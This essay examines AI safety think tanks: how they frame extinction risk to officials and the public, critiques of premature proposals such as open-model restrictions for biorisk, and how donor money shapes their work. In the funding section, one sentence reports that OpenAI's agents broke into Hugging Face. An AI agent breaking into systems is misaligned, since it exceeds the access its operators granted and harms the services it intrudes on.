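The head of CeSIA accepts that it can be sensible not to be fully blunt in a first meeting, if the recommendation doesn't depend on understanding catastrophic risk. DNA synthesis screening is one such recommendation, because a minister who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can still want to stop terrorists from ordering parts of a virus.

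Some audiences also react badly to talk of very powerful AI. The policy writer Dean Ball reported after the Delhi AI summit that global policy circles consider the topic impolite, because people see "AGI", or human-level AI, as an American imperialist idea. In Washington, keeping a low profile may help an organisation avoid some political attacks.

In the post, however, the head of CeSIA warns that if a ministry adopts a recommendation without its rationale, nobody there will know what it was for, so nobody will be able to defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

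An organisation can also leave out its worst fear and still name a harm. Another commenter, who moves in the outer circles of Washington politics, couldn't name anyone who had won over a political operator with the full argument about superintelligence, but had convinced somebody by describing a terrorist cell that uses an unsafe AI model to make a virus. ControlAI's signatures suggest that the commenter is too pessimistic about the superintelligence argument, at least in Britain. Still, the virus argument is honest, since the field does worry about engineered pandemics, and it gives an official something definite to prevent. The ten organisations could have written about viruses or cyberattacks without mentioning takeover, but what they wrote to get officials' attention gave those who were interested nothing to work on.

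Green-Lowe thinks keeping a low profile fails whether or not it convinces politicians. If they think an organisation is an ordinary national security think tank that happens to cover AI, they have no reason to call it in an AI emergency, because Washington has thousands of policy professionals, most of them better connected. If they realise it isn't, they won't call either, because they have caught the organisation misrepresenting itself and doing it badly.

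His argument is stronger against a group that disguises what it is than against one that officials already know for its AI expertise and that only chooses which risks to stress, since officials would still know whom to call. RAND, which really is a mainstream defence research organisation, put "extinction risk" in the title of a paper, so an establishment reputation doesn't require silence about that risk.

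An organisation can also take a halfway position and let others name the risk. AI Safety Connect runs large side events at the international AI summits, where policymakers have heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.999%. The head of CeSIA says some of the policymakers left shaken.

### What moves the public, and what might move a minister

There is experimental evidence against leading with extinction when the aim is to get ordinary people to act. The main source is a preregistered March 2026 trial of 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's pitch to donors on Manifund, describes a plan to have different groups read about different harms from AI, and then measure what people said they would do and whether they took real steps, such as signing a petition.

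On the finished trial's index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored highest, at 100. Job loss scored 58, harm to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger, closeness to the harm and concern for other people predicted willingness to act, but anxiety and fatalism did not.

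*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people before the British trial, also found that existential risk mobilised people least, in every group it looked at. The paper attributes this to people avoiding thoughts of their own death, underestimating exponential growth and being unable to relate the risk to their own lives. Messages about jobs were among the strongest in the earlier test but fairly weak in the British trial, so extinction's low rank looks more dependable than the rest of the ranking.

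Turnout at protests supports the same conclusion. About 300 people came to PauseAI's march in London in February 2026, its biggest up to then.

Still, a September 2026 poll, reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), suggests that most Americans already take the idea of extinction seriously. In experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Hoes and Gilardi found that talk of extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. But Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, notes that large majorities in several countries think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that it isn't yet extremely important to them.

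The trial is less useful as a guide for a think tank that deals mainly with officials. Its participants were members of the public reading a text, while a legislator in a briefing can ask questions and is there partly because their job involves handling risks. Public opinion does reach legislators through elections, but more slowly than a meeting does. All eleven messages also named a harm, so the ranking does not support sending a letter that names none. The lab itself had warned donors that messages that work in a controlled setting may not work outside it.

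Evidence about politicians is scarce. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report by the communications consultancy Teneo, finds that British politicians and the public worry more about safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control than about job losses. This is mildly encouraging for ControlAI, but people who worry about fraud may never have thought about superintelligence.

ControlAI gives enough briefings to test the question directly. It could randomly assign half of them to open with the risk of extinction and half with the risk of engineered pandemics. It could then compare how many legislators in each group sign and what they do over the following year. With 150 legislators, the test could reliably detect only a gap in signatures of roughly 20 percentage points or more, but experts who say that politicians are not receptive to talk of extinction are predicting a gap at least that large.

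## The criticism that solutions come before evidence of a problem

A think tank can work closely on a policy decision, name the harm it fears, and still recommend a remedy before anyone has shown that the harm is likely. Critics often describe this with the image of "solutions looking for problems", which comes from a 1972 paper about how universities make decisions. The paper supports the criticism less than its reputation suggests, but the criticism doesn't depend on it, because evidence can settle whether a particular proposal addresses a real problem. The best-documented example is the dispute over openly released AI models and biological weapons.

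### The garbage can

Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, describe what they call "organized anarchies". Members of these organisations have inconsistent goals, don't really understand how their own work produces results, and drift in and out of decisions. In such a place, a decision is rarely the end of an orderly search for the best answer to a problem. It depends on which of four things happen to arrive together:

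- Problems are anything that people inside or outside the organisation worry about, from pay to a crisis in the news.
- Solutions are somebody's product, and they exist before anyone needs them. A computer, for example, may arrive before anybody has decided what it is for.
- Participants come and go, depending on what else they have to do.
- Choice opportunities are occasions when the organisation has to decide something, such as whom to hire.

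In the garbage can model, a choice opportunity (an occasion for making a decision) is the can into which participants throw the problems and solutions they bring with them. For example, a committee that meets to appoint a dean may spend the afternoon discussing parking.

Cohen and his co-authors turned this into a computer simulation with ten participants, ten choices and 20 problems, which runs for 20 periods. One new choice and two new problems appear in each of the first ten periods. Together the participants supply 5.5 units of effort per period, of which 60% is effective. Each problem takes 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units to solve, depending on how heavy a load the run represents. Three rules then apply in every period:

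1. Each participant works on a single choice. Of those open to them, they pick the one that needs the least further effort.
2. Each problem attaches itself to a single choice on the same basis, so problems also move towards whatever looks nearly finished.
3. The organisation makes a choice as soon as the effective effort spent on it covers all the problems attached to it at that moment.

Suppose a choice has two problems attached, each needing 2.2 units, and participants have already spent 3 of the 4.4 units required. If they spend another 1.4, they make the choice and solve both problems. In the model, this is called resolution. Flight happens if both problems first move to another choice that looks closer to completion. The original choice then has no problems left to delay it, so the organisation makes it without solving either one. Oversight happens when a new choice comes up while all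 the problems are attached to other choices, and somebody makes it before any problem moves to it.

Participants supply 66 units of effective effort over a whole run, which is as much as the heaviest load requires, so every organisation could in principle solve all its problems. Yet across 324 simulated situations, the organisations made nine in ten of their choices on average but left 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved. Only 40% of the choices they made resolved any problem. This share was 55% under a light load and 30% under a moderate one. It was 26% when any problem could enter any choice, and 58% when each problem could enter only one.

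Important choices were less likely than unimportant ones to solve problems. In organisations with a hierarchy, 86% of early important choices were made by flight or oversight, compared with 54% of early unimportant ones. Participants and problems also tended to move together from choice to choice, which would leave people feeling that they were always discussing the same thing. When any problem could enter any choice but each participant was confined to a single choice, nearly every decision was made but almost no problems were solved.

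### What the critics left standing

Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the program and found that its agents move in lockstep, which is not what one would expect of an anarchy. They concluded that the simulation and the theory are incompatible. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, explain the fault. The program uses the same number to direct all participants and problems, so they tend to arrive at a choice together and leave it together. After such a flight, no problem remains and the choice is made automatically. Sometimes the participants have left too, but the program still makes a decision because it counts the effort they spent earlier.

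Johan Olsen, one of the model's three inventors, replied that the design was deliberate and was meant to convey how members of an organisation keep meeting the same problems and never solve them. Fioretti and Lomi still objected that a modeller who writes a pattern into the rules can't then report it as a result.

A more serious problem with using the simulation against think tanks is that it contains no solutions, only a single number in their place, the 60% that scales everybody's effort. The 1972 program therefore never tested the idea critics quote, that solutions go looking for problems. That idea rests on the paper's verbal argument and on the studies of universities behind it.

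Fioretti and Lomi built a new version in which solutions are separate objects. Participants, problems, solutions and choice opportunities all move at random over a grid, and a decision can happen when the right ones land on the same square. Five of the eight original results held up, including the main one, that most decisions solve no problem. The finding that important problems get solved first was among the three that did not. But the main result follows almost entirely from chance because, as they point out, a participant, an opportunity and a solution will meet at random more often than those three and a problem will.

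Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012), in *Garbage Can in the Lab*, tested what real people, who don't wander at random, do in a smaller version of the task. Each group of four people faced eight choices and 16 problems. Most participants behaved roughly as the 1972 rule assumes. The behaviour of the rest varied, which helped their groups coordinate under uncertainty but made learning harder. Bendor and Shotts (2012), in *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory*, presented three models of their own, in which the pattern of decisions depended on how much members disagreed, what they paid attention to and how often they made mistakes. What people want therefore matters more than the image of a garbage can suggests.

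The garbage can model is a good description of something that can happen in an organisation, but it gives no reason to think that this has happened in a particular think tank.

### Windows

The political scientist John Kingdon adapted the idea to explain how issues get onto the US government's agenda. As Stone summarises it, his version has three streams: recognised problems, policy proposals and political events. The streams mostly run independently, and policy changes when they come together. An election, a change of regime or a crisis can create this opportunity, which is called a policy window.

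Stone thinks this describes think tanks well. They keep proposals alive while nobody wants them, cultivate the officials who might, and bring the proposals out when a suitable problem arises. But she also makes a harsher claim, that "problems are constructed in order to justify solutions". A think tank that waits for a flood before promoting its flood insurance scheme is using a policy window, whereas one that tells ministers a flood is coming in order to promote the scheme is manufacturing a problem. In both cases an outsider sees an old proposal attached to a new problem, and can only tell them apart by checking the evidence for the problem.

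### The argument that a proposal has to make

The case for restricting a technology usually depends on three claims:

1. The technology can help to cause a certain harm.
2. It adds to that harm, beyond what people can already do without it.
3. The restriction would reduce the added harm by enough to justify its cost.

Critics of AI safety proposals seldom dispute that the harm is possible, but they deny that AI adds to the risk. This added risk is called the marginal risk, and if it is zero, restricting AI achieves nothing, however terrible the harm. For example, preventing a chatbot from giving out information makes nobody safer if the same information is available in an encyclopedia.

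In 2023 this became an argument about open models, also called open-weight models after their trained parameters, or weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a policy paper led from GovAI, argued that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. Users can remove an open model's safeguards or train it further for a harmful purpose. One of the paper's main examples of harm was help with biological weapons. It recommended rigorous risk assessments before release, more limited forms of access, and government oversight through options such as licensing, liability law and fines.

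The proposal was conditional. Seger and her co-authors wrote that AI at the time arguably fell short of the threshold for the most extreme risks. But they wanted governments and developers to start preparing, and cited other people's work to show that the danger was approaching.

### Following the footnotes

A blogger who writes as 1a3orn looked up every citation in the paper that concerned biological risk. The resulting post, *Propaganda or Science* (2023), sets two requirements for evidence that open models are dangerous. There should be some reason to think that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, such as from search engines or textbooks, and that a lack of information is what stops attackers. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is getting refined uranium, and governments control uranium instead of censoring physics books.

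1a3orn found that none of the citations met both requirements. The best evidence came from Anthropic, which had worked with biosecurity experts who probed its models for more than 150 hours. The company concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small but growing fast, and might become a real danger within two to three years, but it published no data that outsiders could check. Another cited paper, a review of how AI might assist misuse, described the advantage over search engines as an open question.

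In the most cited experiment, students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemics, but no comparison group used search engines. A follow-up using a modified version of Meta's open model Llama 2 also had no such group, and its participants found only some of the information they had been told to look for.

The post's best point is about the missing comparison group. An experiment that only records what people learn from a chatbot will look alarming whether or not they could have learned it elsewhere, so it isn't evidence of added risk. One of the follow-up's researchers agreed in the comments that the follow-up didn't show that current open models significantly increase the risk, because it had no search engine group.

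Other parts of the post are less fair. Commenters pointed to a footnote in which Seger and her co-authors say they aren't claiming that existing models are too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the post should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but complained that the paper makes claims about models at some unspecified date and then recommends action now. 1a3orn had also treated the paper as representative, partly because several AI policy people had praised it, until a reader noticed that all of them were its co-authors.

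The post also casts suspicion on the funder, because Open Philanthropy had supported several of the organisations in the chain of citations. But the lack of a comparison group would be a flaw in the experiment regardless of who funded it.

Evidence that nobody can publish is harder to deal with. An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where some of the experimenters worked, said that people in the field have often been convinced partly by details they consider too dangerous to share. This is believable, but somebody with no evidence might say the same. 1a3orn answered that an organisation asking for laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in whatever it does show. The suggestion was to pay trusted opponents to work jointly on the question. That seems right, and it would cost very little compared with the restrictions at stake.

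### Marginal risk in six steps

A few months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the complaint into a procedure that anyone can follow. Borrowing from the way computer security experts analyse threats, they ask an analyst to do six things:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how large the risk already is without open models.
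3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The seven included the cyberattack section of Seger and her co-authors' paper and the Llama 2 experiment that 1a3orn had criticised. They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show by itself that open models increase the risk.

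Some of Kapoor's co-authors worked at Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies with an interest in open models, but the procedure doesn't always favour those models. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk for faked sexual images of real people, and there had already been victims. People had been able to make such images with photo-editing software for years, but an open model fine-tuned on pictures of one person makes it easy for somebody with no skill, and many of these models run on an ordinary laptop.

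"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", published in February 2024, judged the marginal risk from open models to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. The judgement assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, ministers were worrying about AI-enabled hacking because of Anthropic's Mythos. Mythos is not an open model, so it doesn't prove that open models add to the danger, but it suggests that a finding of low marginal risk holds only for a limited time.

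The assessment also depends heavily on what the analyst compares a model with. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including the internet and closed models that users reach through a company's servers. Another obvious baseline is the best open model already available, but using it can hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose that each of ten successive releases makes an attack one percentage point more likely to succeed than the release before. A regulator who always compares a model with its predecessor will see little added risk each time and approve all ten, though together they have added ten points. The regulator could avoid this by fixing the baseline at a particular date.

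The framework has other limits, which its designers mostly acknowledge. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it can't assess dangers that nobody has thought of. The designers also exclude AI takeover scenarios as speculative. So the best-known tool for testing whether a proposal answers a real problem doesn't cover the problem that many AI safety think tanks care about most.

### How the evidence had moved by 2026

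The missing comparisons began to appear in early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues mention two studies that found language models did not significantly improve people's access to the relevant information compared with the internet. They add that information may not be the main barrier, which was 1a3orn's other point.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports the most informative public test, a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether participants completed a core set of tasks. The trial largely meets both of 1a3orn's requirements, because it had a comparison group and measured practical work instead of written answers.

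The trial could have missed an effect large enough to matter. If about half of the 153 people had AI help, it could reliably detect only a gap of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points or more. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) bases its estimate of deaths from lone attackers on a rise of only ten points among graduates. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Hong and colleagues studied novices and simpler tasks.

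The models have also changed since. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which covers help with known kinds of weapons. In November it judged that the newer Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The timing is not far from the company's 2023 forecast of two to three years, but Anthropic made both the forecast and the later judgement, and a company may treat a model as dangerous out of caution, without proof. Both models are closed and Anthropic can update their safeguards, but the best open models are only some months behind.

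A trial of chatbots may soon be testing the wrong thing anyway. Richard Moulange, one of Seger's co-authors, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he expects people within a few years to send their biology questions to AI agents, which will run specialised biological software and explain the results. Most of that software is already open and has few safeguards.

1a3orn was right in 2023 that the studies cited in the policy paper didn't establish an added risk. Three years later, the best public experiment still hadn't found one for the models it tested, but a leading developer was taking precautions against one in its newer models. Seger and her co-authors had made a forecast and cited poor evidence for it. The forecast has held up better than that evidence, though readers in 2023 had no good way of knowing that it would.

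### Measures that need tools nobody has built

A proposal can also come too early because nobody yet knows how to carry it out. In *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024), Anka Reuel and colleagues compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the state of the technology. They found that several planned measures relied on technical methods that didn't exist or didn't work well enough. This complaint concerns the third claim in the argument for a restriction, that the measure would reduce the harm, so it applies even when everyone agrees about the danger.

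Seger's paper had the same weakness, which it partly acknowledged. It recommended that developers assess how people might modify a model after release, but no reliable method then existed for stopping users from removing a model's safeguards. A regulator with the power to require that open models be safe could have done little except tell companies not to release them.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from models' training data. The resulting models had much less knowledge of the subject but were otherwise about as capable. They were also resistant to attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text. The protection is incomplete, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. But regulators can now ask for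 filtering as an option between an outright ban and unrestricted release. 1a3orn partly anticipated this in 2023, remarking that if further training on virology papers really taught a model so little, developers could release models that had not been trained on such papers.

A premature proposal can still help by telling engineers what to build, but only if it describes the missing tool. An engineer can start work from "we need a safeguard that survives further training", but not from "developers should ensure that open models are safe".

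### The case against waiting

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that demanding too much of it leads governments to neglect certain kinds of risk. Unprecedented harms have left no record, some harms are hard to measure, and AI companies choose what to disclose about their own systems. They add that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation.

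The historical comparison should make people suspicious of companies that ask for more evidence while withholding their own. It is less persuasive against someone like 1a3orn, who asked for a comparison group, which would have required a few more students and some more of the experimenters' time. The history also doesn't show that AI resembles tobacco, since an unfairly accused industry will also ask for proof.

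Their analogy is weaker than their remedy, which is a list of 15 goals for regulation that would produce evidence, such as having developers register their models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar position in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in Science in 2025. They want policy to follow evidence and also to speed up its production, for instance by encouraging tests before release, monitoring harms afterwards, and giving legal protection to outside researchers who examine AI models in good faith. A year before recommending laws that would improve the evidence, Bommasani had helped to lead the work on marginal risk that found it inadequate.

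Proposals to gather information largely escape the criticism that solutions come before problems, because few people dispute the lack of information they address. The main risk is that gathering information becomes an end in itself, with companies filing reports that no official reads. A reporting rule should therefore specify what the government would do if the reports revealed a problem.

### When it makes sense to prepare early

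Drafting a proposal before the evidence is available costs a few months of somebody's salary, but putting it into law can do far more harm. A law restricting open models, for example, could disrupt hospitals and banks that use them to process confidential data on their own machines, as well as some kinds of safety research that require access to the weights. Drafting a measure should therefore require little evidence, passing it should require more, and making it binding should require more still. Whittlestone's advice to write blueprints while governments aren't interested applies only to drafting.

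Preparing early makes most sense when the harm would be severe and a late response couldn't undo it. A developer can still release a model after a six-month delay, but can't take back a dangerous one after releasing it. If evidence of the danger will probably arrive only after the release, waiting for it means letting the release go ahead.

The size of the worst case matters too. 1a3orn noted that the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States killed five people, and argued that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit might outweigh even a hundred such attacks. A commenter objected that the comparison should be with a pandemic as bad as Covid or worse, since a small chance of millions of deaths can outweigh many small attacks. Both calculations are correct, and which one applies depends on the marginal risk, here how likely AI is to help cause the rare, very deadly case.

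Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. When a commenter defended temporary regulation, 1a3orn doubted that it would stay temporary, because regulators are cautious and some campaigners want the limits to tighten over time. A law can address part of this worry by applying only to models that fail a specified test and by expiring unless the legislature renews it. The legislature could pass such a law before anyone had shown that a dangerous model existed, and it would restrict no one until a model failed the test.

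A think tank that proposes such a law should also say what would make it withdraw the proposal. Seger and her co-authors could have said in one sentence that they would drop biological weapons from their case if a controlled trial, large enough to detect a ten-point difference, found that a leading model without safeguards gave novices no more help than the internet did. 1a3orn could then have looked for that result instead of checking a list of footnotes.

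## How funding, status and careers shape what gets studied

Critics give several reasons why think tanks publish research that no official can use: a few donors control the money, papers earn more respect than lobbying, staff are looking after their careers, and nobody can tell which work made a difference. Some of these explanations lead to different predictions. For example, a think tank that takes orders from one donor should have a narrow agenda, while one that will study whatever somebody might pay for should have a wide one.

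### How concentrated the money is

Most of the money comes through Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who want grants or jobs in the field, has estimates for eleven funders:

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
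| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | at least $50 million |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and would supply about 56% in 2026, while the total more than tripled. The estimates are rough because some money is counted twice when funders give through one another, and Longview's 2026 figure is double its total for the first half of the year. They cover technical research as well as policy. In mid-2025, Green-Lowe put Coefficient's spending on AI governance alone at more than $100 million a year.

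Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that more than $200 million came from donors other than herself and her husband.

Far more funding may come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Many of its founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism (AFP, *From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026), a movement that tries to work out which ways of helping do the most good. AI safety is one of its main causes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. It also cites a widely shared estimate that the leading American AI companies could add at least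 $37 billion a year to intended giving.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gave a similar figure of $40 billion in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this figure depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares.

If AI safety got 2% of $37 billion, that would be more than the eleven funders gave it in all of 2025. But many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and charities working on poverty and animal welfare are also hoping for the money. A historian of philanthropy told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

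Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* uses the same estimate to warn that the money may also arrive faster than anyone can use it. Donors in a hurry will favour organisations that can grow quickly, and the easiest way for a think tank to grow is to take on more subjects.

### Why one lobbying group lost its funding

In 2025 Green-Lowe announced that the Center for AI Policy would have to close within 30 days unless it raised more money. Green-Lowe explained in *Please Donate to CAIP* that the field's usual donors had turned the center down. The appeal failed, and the center stopped work that summer.

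He later published the refusals. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, praised the group's policy thinking but doubted its "political aptitudes". It also said it set an "especially high bar" for advocacy organisations of this legal type because gifts to them get worse tax treatment. It added that several other groups were now doing good advocacy. Longview replied that it knew of more promising opportunities than its donors could fund.

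The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker, sent a standard form. One of its managers later told Green-Lowe he worried that the group was blurring the distinction between AI that is merely unreliable and AI that wipes out humanity. Green-Lowe answered that three of the group's recent articles had explicitly mentioned extinction. In this case, a funder was making the complaint about unnamed risks against an advocacy group.

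Green-Lowe gives too little weight to tax law. American donors can deduct gifts to an ordinary charity, which may do research and a limited amount of lobbying, but not gifts to an organisation set up mainly to lobby. Some of the preference for research would therefore remain even if all grant-makers had worked as lobbyists. *Devaluing the Think Tank* (Troy, 2012) describes how centrist Democrats worked around the rule in the 1980s. They founded the Democratic Leadership Council, whose donors got no deduction, and the council then created a tax-exempt think tank to supply it with ideas.

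Funders have another reason to be cautious about lobbying. Clumsy lobbying can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law, whereas a useless paper only wastes money.

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe blames grantmakers. He looked up the staff of five large AI safety funders and found the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and five political advocates. He counted someone with a long career in politics as one advocate, two to four years as half, and about a year of internships as 15%. Only one person clearly qualified as a full advocate. He thinks researchers find it easier to see the merits of other researchers' proposals.

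By his figures, there are 3.8 researchers per advocate among funders and 3.6 in the field. This similarity doesn't show whether the funders shaped the field or the field shaped the funders, because a field full of researchers will supply researchers as both grant-makers and applicants.

Green-Lowe was also explaining why donors had rejected him. A reader of his appeal pointed out that when every major funder declines to fund a well-known group, there is usually a reason, and that funders have little incentive to publish it.

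A better test of Green-Lowe's explanation is whether grants change when the staff do. Open Philanthropy hired a governance specialist in April 2025, just after refusing to fund the Center for AI Policy, and by mid-2026 Coefficient was advertising jobs in Washington on US AI policy. If the share of Coefficient's grants going to advocacy doesn't rise over the next couple of years, the explanation will look weak.

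### What donors rule out

The clearest case of a donor limiting the field's work comes from inside Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, the foundation set up by Moskovitz and Tuna, had indicated that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance, discussed this in *lukeprog's quick takes* around the end of 2024.

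Muehlhauser thought the restriction should make little practical difference. Other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, he wrote, and after years of searching his team had found only a few proposals good enough to recommend. A critic replied that people have less reason to found a conservative AI safety group if they know the largest donor isn't interested. If so, the restriction is partly causing the shortage of proposals. Both men would expect few proposals, so the low number doesn't show which of them is right.

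A funder can rule out a kind of work without choosing the research questions. When Coefficient Giving invites applications, it leaves applicants a lot of room. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance covered policy, law, international coordination, technical governance and "strategic analysis". Grants typically ran from $200,000 to $2 million a year, and applicants could ask for general support. A think tank could win one of these grants without settling on a problem.

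Stone found a closer fit in international development, where the research agendas of sponsored think tanks largely match their funders' policy interests. She mentions a Lithuanian finance institute that observers said existed because foreign institutions wanted local partners and encouraged their creation when there were none. But funders also seek out organisations that already agree with them, which would produce the same match. A think tank changing its subject soon after changing its donor would be evidence of influence.

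### The charge that donors dictate

Some critics claim that donors use think tanks to impose their agenda on governments. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics in the report feared that the fellows would shift officials' attention from existing harms to distant catastrophes, which might benefit the largest AI companies.

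Critics repeated the charge much more loudly in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning about AI that drew 173 million views within weeks. The heads of several AI companies then endorsed ways of pacing AI development. Trump administration officials responded by attacking effective altruism. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's under secretary for research calling its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

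The most detailed version of the accusation comes from the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It describes a loop in which AI companies commission safety tests, safety organisations publish alarming results, donors subsidise journalists who cover the danger, and the resulting fear increases demand for more testers and regulators. The foundation adds that investors in AI companies fund the organisations that assess those companies.

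Many of these links are real, but they show only that one party had a chance to influence another. To show that donors dictate research, the foundation would need a case in which a donor changed a question or a finding. One of its own examples also weakens its argument. It objects that METR, which tests AI models, works with RAND, and that RAND gets more than half its money from the US government. If so, RAND gets more from the government than from any AI safety donor.

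### Who spread the accusation

Johnston (2026) investigated where the attacks came from in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the newsletter Model Republic. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine themes, such as the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". All nine themes had circulated before Coxon resigned and spiked just afterwards.

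Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with a stake in the outcome, including the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Leading the Future, a political group with industry ties that opposes AI regulation. But Johnston also found that commentators with no known industry links posted heavily, as did a few people on the left who see safety fears as industry hype.

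Johnston's analysis is good evidence that industry-linked accounts amplified the accusation. It is weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign, because such a prominent resignation would make many people post at once anyway. He also chose accounts that were already promoting the attacks, so the data can't show what share of the wider argument came from industry. He is not neutral either, since he founded a watchdog group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct. He accepts that well-funded groups are promoting the message about AI risk and deserve scepticism.

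Think tanks that take money from AI companies and argue against regulation face the same question, and their donors have a more direct financial interest. A strict law could cost a developer billions, while donors to safety groups usually have no product to protect. Green-Lowe is confident that the industry spends far more on influence in Washington than AI safety donors do, but admits he doesn't have the figures.

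In both cases, readers need to know who gave money, how much they gave, and whether they saw drafts. Readers still have to check the argument, because an analysis paid for by a company can be correct.

### Donors who own part of the industry

Industry money and safety money are less clearly separate than they used to be. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson has said that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but they have not disclosed which one. The transfer removes the private gain but leaves some conflict of interest, because the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise.

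The founders' pledges and the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI create the same difficulty on a larger scale. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. For example, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

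Some critics therefore have the opposite concern to the Foundation for Freedom Online. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. International bodies have faced the same complaint. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that a supposedly independent UN panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

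A researcher could test both versions of the claim in a few weeks by classifying the published positions of forty organisations and comparing them with their funding. If donors' shareholdings shape policy work, think tanks that depend on those donors should be less willing than others to support measures that would sharply reduce the value of those holdings, such as a ban on superintelligence. If Foundation for Freedom Online is right, the same think tanks should be more supportive than others of rules that give outside testers more power.

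### A donor's aim is still an aim

Critics sometimes say both that donors dictate the agenda of AI safety think tanks and that these think tanks have no clear problem. The two claims conflict, because the four-part test for problem focus doesn't depend on who chose the problem. Suppose a donor fears that humans will lose control of the largest AI models, and pays ten organisations to campaign for a law requiring a licence to train them. The organisations have a named harm and a legislature that can act on it, and they will know when the law has passed.

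One can object that a billionaire shouldn't choose the problem a think tank studies. That is a serious objection about democracy, and it would apply equally to precise research.

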